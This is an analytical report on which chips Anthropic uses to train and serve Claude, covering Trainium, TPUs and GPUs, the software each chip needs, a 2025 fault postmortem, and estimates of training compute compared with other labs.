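Speed tests and price estimates don't show whether a laboratory can train a leading model from start to finish on TPUs or Trainium. Google has shown that it can be done on TPUs, which it used for the first Gemini models in 2023 and for later ones. But Google designs the chip, writes its compiler and employs the people who train Gemini, so its success doesn't show how well an outside customer would do. Anthropic is the main test of that, but it has published little about its training hardware.

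### The chips behind Claude and Nova

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) says the Claude 3 models were trained on hardware from AWS and Google Cloud, using the software frameworks PyTorch, JAX and Triton. Anthropic later gave almost the same description for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Neither description names a chip, and both clouds rent out Nvidia GPUs as well as their own chips. Triton is mainly a language for programming GPUs, so Anthropic probably used some GPUs. JAX is the usual way to program TPUs, although it also runs on GPUs. None of the three frameworks is specific to Trainium, but the lists may be incomplete.

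According to the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Anthropic declined to disclose the type and number of chips for Claude Opus 4, the length of the final training run or its total compute, calling this information proprietary. It also kept the split between its cloud providers confidential.

Anthropic has since been more direct about the kinds of chip it uses. In April 2026 it wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. In November, co-founder Tom Brown added AMD's GPUs to the list in a video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed. These statements are good evidence that every kind of chip does some training, but they don't show how much each kind does. Brown's statement would be true even if AMD GPUs had done only a small part of one model's reinforcement learning.

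Other people have made stronger claims. Analysts at SemiAnalysis stated that Claude Opus 4.5 ran mostly on TPUs and Trainium, but Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown that would confirm it. gentic.news took a remark about Anthropic's "latest models" to mean that the full training run for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on Trainium. That is unlikely, because Anthropic first released the model in June 2024, about six months before Trainium2 became generally available. When Amazon later announced another $4 billion investment in Anthropic, it still described training on Trainium as a plan for future models.

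Amazon has been more specific about its own models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) lists first-generation Trainium chips alongside Nvidia's A100 and H100, but doesn't specify what each was used for. *HLAT* (2024) describes a language model pretrained on first-generation Trainium. The paper shows that pretraining on Trainium works, but HLAT was never a frontier model.

| Model | Training hardware, according to the developer |
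|---|---|
| Gemini | TPUs |
| HLAT | first-generation Trainium |
| Amazon Nova | first-generation Trainium, Nvidia A100 and H100 |
| Claude 3, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | hardware from AWS and Google Cloud, chips not named |
| Claude in 2026 | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, shares not given |

### What Trainium does for Claude

Serving is the best-documented use of Trainium. Amazon, Anthropic and outside analysts all say that Claude answers customers from these chips.

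There is also fairly good evidence that Anthropic uses these chips for reinforcement learning. Chen and Patel report that the company generates its training attempts on Trainium2 and Trainium3. This is an analysts' account, but it fits how Anthropic describes the work. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, called reinforcement learning "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function" in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*. A chip that already serves Claude can do most of this work with the same software.

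Pretraining is the least certain use of these chips. Constellation Research and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) both say that Anthropic trains Claude on Project Rainier, but neither says which stage of training. Albergotti's account of runs that pause during the day doesn't show which stage either. A pretraining run can stop and resume from a saved copy, but stopping for half of every day would double the time it takes. The evening runs were therefore more likely reinforcement learning, experiments or training of smaller models.

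Anthropic's accounts suggest that it does a lot of research on chips from Amazon and Google. Of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion went to research and other uses besides serving its models. SpaceX's GPUs arrived only in May. Even if Anthropic had paid the full price of $1.25 billion a month in May and June and used those GPUs only for research, about $3.4 billion of the $5.9 billion would have gone to other suppliers, chiefly Amazon and Google. Some of that money may have paid for Nvidia GPUs in their clouds.

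Anthropic almost certainly uses Trainium for some training, most likely for reinforcement learning. It may also have pretrained a leading Claude model on Trainium, but no public document establishes that.

### The software each chip needs

Researchers write a model in Python, using a framework such as PyTorch or JAX. The code consists of operations like multiplying two matrices, and other software turns each operation into instructions for a particular chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or a few together.

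On Nvidia GPUs, this software is CUDA, which includes a programming language, a compiler and large libraries of ready-made kernels. PyTorch can therefore run in eager mode, starting the matching kernel as soon as Python reaches an operation. Researchers can look at each result before going on, which makes it easy to try new ideas and find mistakes.

Programs for TPUs are usually written in JAX and compiled with XLA. JAX goes through the code once without real data and records the operations as a graph. XLA then compiles the whole graph into one program, which lets it merge neighbouring operations so that intermediate results don't have to go to HBM and back. It can also plan memory use and insert the communication between chips. However, compiling takes time, and the program works only for the array sizes XLA compiled it for.

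Amazon's equivalent is Neuron, which has a compiler, a runtime that loads programs onto the chip, and a kernel language called NKI (Neuron Kernel Interface). *DIFFLET* (2026), which presents a fast engine for running image-generation models on Trainium2, describes how developers typically use Neuron. They compile the model in advance for fixed array sizes, and if an input has a different size, they either pad it or compile another version. For example, a 1,500-token prompt in a program compiled for 2,048 tokens leaves 27% of the positions empty.

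NKI lets engineers write kernels by hand and control every movement of data between HBM and the chip's own memory. This can make a model much faster, but an NKI kernel can't be used on a TPU or a GPU.

### Moving a model to another chip

A model's weights are numbers, so they can move to another chip unchanged. The software may need adapting, but according to *HLAT*, moving a model from the Hugging Face library to Trainium takes only simple code changes in certain layers.

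Most of the work of moving a model to a different kind of chip is making it run fast. Engineers have to replace the hand-written kernels and divide the model among the chips again, because a split that works well on 64 Trainium2 chips connected in a torus may work poorly on 72 GPUs connected through switches. They also need a serving program and debugging tools for each platform.

They then have to check that the model still gives the same answers, which is hard because chips round numbers and may add them in different orders. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first, then 256, gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.

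Small differences between chips rarely matter to a customer, but they can matter in reinforcement learning. If a model generates its attempts at a task on Trainium and another kind of chip updates its weights, the model will assign slightly different probabilities to the same text on each chip. Unless the training method corrects for this, the updates will be based on a slightly different model from the one that generated the attempts.

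Brown said that each chip needs its own training and serving software, which is expensive and difficult to build. Adding a new chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, Anthropic used its Mythos model to move Claude to AMD GPUs. Mythos had Claude running in three days with almost no human help, and wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels.

If AI can do this routinely, the main drawback of using several kinds of chip will shrink sharply. But Brown didn't say how fast Claude ran on the AMD chips after three days, or how long it took to prepare them for customers. AMD's GPUs are also much more like Nvidia's than TPUs or Trainium chips are, so this was probably one of the easier moves.

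### PyTorch training on Trainium3

Amazon's older software for PyTorch was a poor fit for research. It went through XLA and used lazy execution, in which operations accumulate until the program reaches a marker that tells the compiler to process them. Researchers had to add these markers throughout their code. The software also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model across chips, so researchers had to learn different ones. Chen and Patel describe this as a major deterrent for anyone moving code from GPUs.

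In October 2026 they tried the replacement, TorchNeuron, on Trainium3 racks with TorchTitan, a PyTorch program for training large models. TorchNeuron has an eager mode and supports PyTorch's own compiler and standard tools. In principle, a researcher only has to change "cuda" to "neuron" where the code chooses a device.

Chen and Patel considered the profiler, which shows what each part of the chip is doing at every moment, far better than Nvidia's or AMD's. They also praised Amazon's automated testing, which uses up to 80,000 processor cores. But they ran into a couple of bugs and wrote that the software was nowhere near as mature as CUDA.

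Their view that Trainium had suited serving better than research is therefore mostly about software that Amazon is now replacing. It also applies less to Anthropic than to most customers. Chen and Patel say the new software is for people who aren't kernel engineers at a leading laboratory. Anthropic has such engineers and, according to Rao, builds its own compilers. Even so, its researchers soon abandon many of the model designs they try, and few of those justify hand-written kernels, so better PyTorch support could move more of that work from GPUs to Trainium.

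### Three faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults, two of which occurred only on TPUs.

| Fault | Where | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | several platforms | Sonnet 4; worst on 31 August |
| Wrong settings on TPU servers | TPUs only | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
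| Compiler bug | TPUs only | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks; also Opus 3 |

The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ (2025). It was not specific to any one chip. The second fault caused errors as Claude generated tokens, so it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

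The third fault was in the XLA compiler. To choose the next token, a model gives every possible token a probability, and the serving program picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them. In late August it changed the code for this step, which exposed an old compiler bug. Some of the calculations ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could give different results for which token was most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left out. The bug depended on details such as the batch size, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

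Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. The company's tests had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults had "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company didn't find the effect on Opus 3 until 12 September.

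Anthropic fixed the TPU faults by undoing the changes that had triggered them. The routing fix took longer because it had to reach each cloud separately. According to FAUN.dev, it was complete on Google's Vertex AI on 16 September and on Amazon's Bedrock on 18 September, a day after Anthropic marked the incident as resolved.

Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip doesn't fully explain either TPU fault, because a company that used only Nvidia GPUs could also have a compiler bug or a wrong setting. But Anthropic had more combinations of model and hardware to test, and the faults were harder to diagnose. Using several kinds of chip also limited the damage, because the two TPU faults didn't affect answers from Trainium or GPUs.

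Such accounts are rare. Anthropic says that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it had a strong reason to here because customers had noticed the problem. Nobody outside the company would notice a fault that ruined a week of pretraining, so the lack of published training failures is very weak evidence that training on TPUs and Trainium goes smoothly.

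### What Anthropic gains from using several chips

The clearest benefit of using several kinds of chips is having more sources of supply. When Anthropic ran short of computing power in 2026, it could rent Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX while it waited for more TPUs and Trainium chips, because its software ran on all three. Having alternatives should also help Anthropic negotiate, although too little is public about the prices it pays to show by how much.

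Anthropic can afford to duplicate engineering work across chips. Even 200 engineers for each of four kinds of chip, at $1 million a year each, would add only about 2% to its compute bill at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Delay may be a bigger problem, because every new model has to run well on several platforms and a design that suits one chip may be slow on another.

Rao says that Anthropic uses its chips "fungibly", meaning that it uses each platform for research, internal work and serving. According to Forlini, the S-1 describes a software layer that assigns work to the different chips and took years to build. Serving is the easiest work to move between chips, because each request is small and can go to any chip that already has the model loaded. But Anthropic can't treat all its chips as one pool. A large pretraining run is much harder to move, because engineers would have to stop it, divide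 the model differently and check that training continued normally, and the new cluster would need enough free chips on one fast network. Rao also says that Anthropic never lets compute for developing models fall below a certain level, even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

The third benefit Anthropic claims is influence over Trainium's design. Rao says that Anthropic works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, to shape future chips. Jassy also spoke of progress the companies had made together in Anthropic's announcement of the April 2026 deal. Both companies benefit from describing the partnership this way, and neither has named a feature that Amazon added at Anthropic's request. Some influence is still likely, since Anthropic is by far the chip's most important customer. It probably affects software sooner than hardware, because Amazon can change a compiler within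 weeks, while a new chip takes years.

Anthropic can influence Trainium's design only by showing Amazon what its models need. It warns in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use this to compete with it. Amazon can also use any improvement to Trainium for its own Nova models and rent the better chips to Anthropic's rivals.

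## How much training compute the deals give Anthropic

Half a million Trainium2 chips and one million Ironwood TPUs could do about 6 × 10^27 FLOP of training in 90 days. The largest Claude model is probably trained with closer to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. This is because many of the TPUs haven't arrived, the two kinds of chip can't easily be used together in one training run, and Anthropic also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments.

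### The ceilings

All figures are for BF16 unless stated otherwise. Half a million Trainium2 chips, at 667 teraFLOP/s each, have a combined peak of:

500,000 × 667 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Over 90 days at 30% MFU, the chips do:

3.3 × 10^20 × 0.30 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The same calculation for a million Ironwoods, at 2,307 teraFLOP/s each, gives about seven times as much.

| Fleet | Peak FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | 90 days at 30% MFU | 90 days at 40% MFU |
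|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 Trainium2 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 337,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 1,000,000 Ironwood | 2.3 × 10^21 | 2.33 million | 5.4 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^27 |

Counting in FP8 would roughly double the FLOP but hardly change the number of H100-equivalents, because the H100's rating would double too. Epoch AI considers conversions to H100-equivalents most accurate for training.

The figure of half a million Trainium chips is Amazon's count from October 2025 and is now too low to serve as a ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the Indiana campus at about 700,000 Trainium2 chips in December 2025 and estimates that it grew by another 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about 300,000 chips, in the first half of 2026. The timing fits Anthropic's statement in April that significant Trainium2 capacity would come online in the second quarter. One million chips is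 therefore a better figure for late 2026, and it raises the 90-day total at 30% MFU to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The BF16 result barely changes if some of the newer chips are Trainium3.

### TPUs that haven't arrived

Chip production probably doesn't limit the TPU deal. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs to all its customers in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, for a total of almost 1.3 million over the two quarters.

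Installing them takes longer, and the Apollo and Blackstone debt gives a rough schedule. The $34.5 billion covers more than one gigawatt of TPU systems, and investors release it in about 16 stages as racks arrive, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Epoch AI expects investors to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. At a steady rate from June 2026, they would have paid about a third of the $34.5 billion by early December 2026.

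One gigawatt runs about 900,000 Ironwoods at 1,100 watts each, so a third of the systems is about 300,000 chips. Epoch AI allows between half a quarter and two quarters between a chip's delivery and its first use. With a delay of one quarter, only about 150,000 of these chips would have been running in early December. Broadcom's comments also describe a fleet that is still growing. In September it called Anthropic's one-gigawatt deployment "already underway", according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and its chief executive said that Ironwood shipments for Anthropic were ramping up, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

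A 2025 estimate put Anthropic's purchase at 400,000 chips. A full gigawatt is more than twice what those chips would need, so Anthropic has apparently ordered more since. Anthropic's announcement said "up to" one million TPUs, but SemiAnalysis had described the company's demand as "at least" one million, so the eventual fleet could exceed that number.

Less is known about the TPUs that Anthropic rents directly from Google. If between a third and a half of the 600,000 were running in early December, the two groups together would total 350,000 to 600,000 chips. Using a central figure of 500,000 Ironwoods cuts the 90-day total from 5.4 × 10^27 to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

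### One kind of chip at a time

Trainium chips and TPUs would work poorly together in a single pretraining run. They are in different companies' data centres, run different software and round numbers differently, and at every step the faster group would have to wait for the slower one. Anthropic could work around some of this, but it would gain little, since adding a million Trainium2 chips to 500,000 Ironwoods would increase the rated speed by 58% at best. It makes more sense to pretrain on one fleet and use the other for other work, such as reinforcement learning for the same model.

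The Ironwoods are the larger of the two fleets, but they aren't all in one place. One of Google's networks can join up to 147,456 of them. The Fluidstack sites vary in size, and Epoch AI lists five with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity:

| Site | Developer | IT capacity | Ironwoods that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | 390,000 |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | 340,000 |
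| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | 220,000 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | 190,000 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | 150,000 |

The last column again assumes 1,100 watts per chip. Developers borrowed money for these sites before they began building, so most of this space probably wasn't ready in 2026. A training run on 100,000 to 150,000 Ironwoods would fit in one of Google's largest networks, or at any of the five sites once they're finished. A run on all 500,000 would have to span several locations.

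### Chips that serve customers

According to Downing, less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research. Serving therefore cost less than $3.0 billion. The total bill for the first half of 2025 was $2.334 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

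In 2025 the serving share was larger, at about 40% of the total. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year, and infers from a reported gross margin of 40% that it spent $2.7 billion on serving.

The decline happened even though revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, because serving costs fell sharply relative to revenue. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving for each dollar customers paid in 2025, and at most 18 cents in the first half of 2026.

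The split between research and serving may have changed since June. Cape Fear Advisors says Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Anthropic bought a lot of it in the third quarter. However, if serving still cost 18 cents per dollar of revenue, it would have accounted for $3.1 billion of the $9.9 billion bill, or 31%. Two-thirds for research is a reasonable central assumption, although the research share could have fallen to half if Anthropic bought the extra chips mainly to serve customers.

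Taking away a third of the Ironwoods leaves about 333,000, which could do 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

### Why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP

The price of computing power varies widely between suppliers. SpaceX rents 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes they are Blackwells, equal to about 280,000 H100s, so Google pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. An Ironwood at $1.60 an hour works out at $0.69 per H100-equivalent. If Anthropic pays SpaceX a similar price, each dollar it spends there buys less than a sixth of the rated speed it would buy on Ironwood. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute, half of the third-quarter bill, could then have provided well under a fifth of Anthropic's computing power.

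Chips also do different amounts of useful arithmetic per hour, depending on the work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an MFU of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and its appendix uses a lower range for reinforcement learning. Experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Decoding for customers also has a low MFU.

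If research takes two-thirds of the chip-hours at an average MFU of 15%, and serving takes the other third at 5%, research accounts for 86% of the FLOP. If a final training run takes 15% of the research chip-hours at 30% MFU, and the other research averages 10%, the final run accounts for 35% of the research FLOP.

It is therefore safer to apply the shares to the number of chips, then multiply by the final run's MFU. This still assumes that a typical research chip costs about as much per hour as a typical serving chip. If Anthropic did most of its research on cheap long-term capacity and served customers from SpaceX's expensive GPUs, research would have more than two-thirds of the chips.

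### Experiments and the final run

Laboratories use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. They try out ideas on small models, generate training data and train models that they later abandon. Anthropic hasn't published what share of its research compute goes to final runs, but there are estimates for three other companies.

Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its $5 billion in research compute spending in 2024, or 9.6%, on the final training runs of released models. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their research compute costs when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that training their published models accounted for 12.3% of those costs at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They suggest that a company behind the frontier can copy what already works, so it needs fewer experiments.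 That would explain MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's. Anthropic is at the frontier, so OpenAI's share of roughly 10% is probably the best guide to Anthropic's.

These shares cover a whole year, whereas a final run may last only three months. A laboratory that puts 10% of a year's research compute into one 90-day run uses about 40% of its research chips during those 90 days. Applied to the 333,000 Ironwoods left after serving, that gives the run about 133,000 chips, which fit in one of Google's largest networks:

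133,000 × 2,307 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP

### Low, central and high cases

The low case changes every assumption to reduce the estimate, and the high case does the opposite. The last two rows repeat the calculation for Trainium2 with the same shares, MFU and run length.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwoods running | 300,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share not serving customers | 50% | 67% | 75% |
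| Share of those in the final run | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Ironwoods in the run | 37,500 | 133,000 | 375,000 |
| MFU | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Length of run | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| **Training compute on Ironwood** | **1.3 × 10^26** | **7.2 × 10^26** | **2.7 × 10^27** |
| Trainium2 chips running | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |
| **Training compute on Trainium2** | **6.5 × 10^25** | **4.1 × 10^26** | **1.1 × 10^27** |

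The low case is a training run on about four Ironwood pods. The high case would need more than 400 megawatts, which only Meridian Arc among the five Fluidstack sites could supply. It also needs all one million TPUs to be running, so it is more plausible for 2027 than 2026.

The number of Ironwoods running affects the result most. With the other assumptions at their central values, 300,000 Ironwoods give 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP and a million give 1.4 × 10^27. Raising the MFU from 20% to 40% raises the result from 4.8 to 9.6 × 10^26, and raising the final run's share from 25% to 50% raises it from 4.5 to 9.0 × 10^26. The serving share matters least, and varying it gives results from 5.4 to 8.1 × 10^26.

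The table holds number format and run length fixed, but either could matter as much as MFU. Training entirely in FP8 could nearly double the total. A 60-day run would lower the total by a third, and a 120-day run would raise it by a third.

The final run also includes reinforcement learning, which Anthropic can do on other chips. If reinforcement learning took as many chip-hours as pretraining, on equally fast chips but at 10% MFU instead of 30%, it would add a third to the pretraining compute and bring the central case to 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

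The largest training run may not be on TPUs. In April 2026, Anthropic still called AWS its primary training provider. If Anthropic meant that it pretrains on Trainium2, the central estimate falls to 4.1 × 10^26, but it didn't specify a chip or a stage of training.

### Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025

Epoch AI starts from Anthropic's total power, not from the number of chips in each deal. Its AI Chip Users model uses a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Trainium2 accounts for about 52% of this power in the model, and Nvidia GPUs and TPUs for the rest. Epoch AI then converts each part:

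- **Trainium2.** About 720 megawatts at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt gives 540,000.
- **GPUs and TPUs.** About 660 megawatts at 977 per megawatt gives 650,000.

The total is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Epoch AI counts in FP8, but the total would be nearly the same in BF16.

OpenAI's memo to its investors is weak evidence of Anthropic's computing capacity, since OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Trainium2's share matters much less, since raising it from 20% to 80% would lower the total compute by only 15%.

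Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power at roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI uses spending to estimate OpenAI's capacity at 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic would have about 690,000 at 42% of that, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's interval for the company.

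Cheaper chips could explain much of the gap. If Anthropic paid a third less than OpenAI for the same computing power, its spending would imply about 1.03 million. Growth late in the year would explain more, because chips that arrive in December increase the year-end total but add little to the year's spending. The higher figure also has support from Epoch AI's estimate that the Trainium campuses in Indiana and Mississippi gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, not counting any GPUs or TPUs.

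Epoch AI's total, with the 2025 research share of 60% and the central assumption of 40% for the final run, implies 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP for a 90-day run around the end of 2025. This is close to the central estimate for Ironwood a year later, even though Anthropic's fleet has grown a lot by then, because the later estimate counts only Ironwood chips and this one counts every kind. A run of this size on Trainium2 alone would have used about half of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic had in Epoch AI's model.

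Informal estimates put the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos model, from around the same time, at about 10^27 FLOP. These are guesses based on the company's chip supply, so they can't confirm a calculation that starts from the same supply. They also tend to assume FP8 and 40% utilisation. On those assumptions, 300,000 Trainium2 chips do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, but the same chips do only 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the same period in BF16 at 30% utilisation.

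### How much comes from GPUs

Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, covered all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. If the price per chip hasn't changed, the full fee of about $3.1 billion a month pays for at least 700,000 H100-equivalents. At the price Google pays SpaceX, the same fee would pay for about 940,000.

| Part of Anthropic's capacity, December 2026 | H100-equivalents |
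|---|---|
| 1,000,000 Trainium2 chips | 670,000 |
| 500,000 Ironwoods | 1.17 million |
| Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, if fully delivered | 700,000–940,000 |
| GPUs and older TPUs already in use at the end of 2025 | about 650,000 |
| Total | 3.2–3.4 million |

Trainium2 and Ironwood make up a little over half of this total. Amazon's and Google's chips could account for as much as 78% if nearly all of the older 650,000 are TPUs. So Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Trainium and TPUs, although it probably spends more on GPUs than on the two combined.

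The total leaves out the Mississippi campus's growth in 2026 and the smaller cloud suppliers. It also assumes Anthropic has kept all the chips it had a year earlier.

GPUs can still matter a lot for a particular model. If Anthropic used all of Colossus 1 for one 90-day run at 30% MFU, the run would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost as much as in the central Ironwood case.

The whole fleet is another check on the central case. If Anthropic ran 3.3 million H100-equivalents for a year and used two-thirds of them for research, and 10% of that research compute went to final training runs at 30% MFU, those runs would total about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. That is enough for about three models of the central size, or one close to the high case.

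The balance should shift towards Amazon's and Google's chips in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors lists payments for long-term commitments that rise from $5.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 to an average of $7.3 billion a quarter in 2027, mostly to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. The payments to Microsoft will be for GPUs, but either side can end the SpaceX agreements during the year.

### Comparison with OpenAI, Google and xAI

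Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives totals for five developers at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which makes Grok. The last column shows how much compute each fleet could deliver in 90 days if the company used the whole fleet for training, in BF16 at 30% MFU.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.0 × 10^27 |
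| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.4 × 10^27 |

OpenAI's figure is among the more certain because the company disclosed its power capacity. Google DeepMind's is much less certain. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, but Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half DeepMind uses. Its estimate was 46% of the chips in operation. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published chip counts for Colossus. It used almost all of that capacity itself at the time.

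If both companies used the same share of their compute for their largest model, at the same utilisation, OpenAI could have given its model about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic. This difference is small compared with the factor of 20 between the low and high cases for one Anthropic run. Anthropic could easily have trained the larger model by using a bigger share of its compute for the final run.

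OpenAI probably still had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2026, though there are no equally detailed totals for that date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, which would mean over 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Sacra, and its fleet would have nearly tripled, to about 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

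SpaceXAI has probably fallen further behind, partly because of Anthropic's contracts. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, which would bring the two Colossus sites to about 2.1 million. SpaceX rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, which would leave roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million for Grok.

Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 1 million H100s in the second quarter of 2026 and 2 million in the third. The third-quarter shipments alone exceeded Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's entire fleet at the end of 2025. If DeepMind received 46% of both quarters' chips, its fleet would already have grown to nearly 3 million H100-equivalents, without counting other quarters or Google's Nvidia GPUs. Some of those TPUs went to Anthropic and other customers, but DeepMind has probably also kept its lead.
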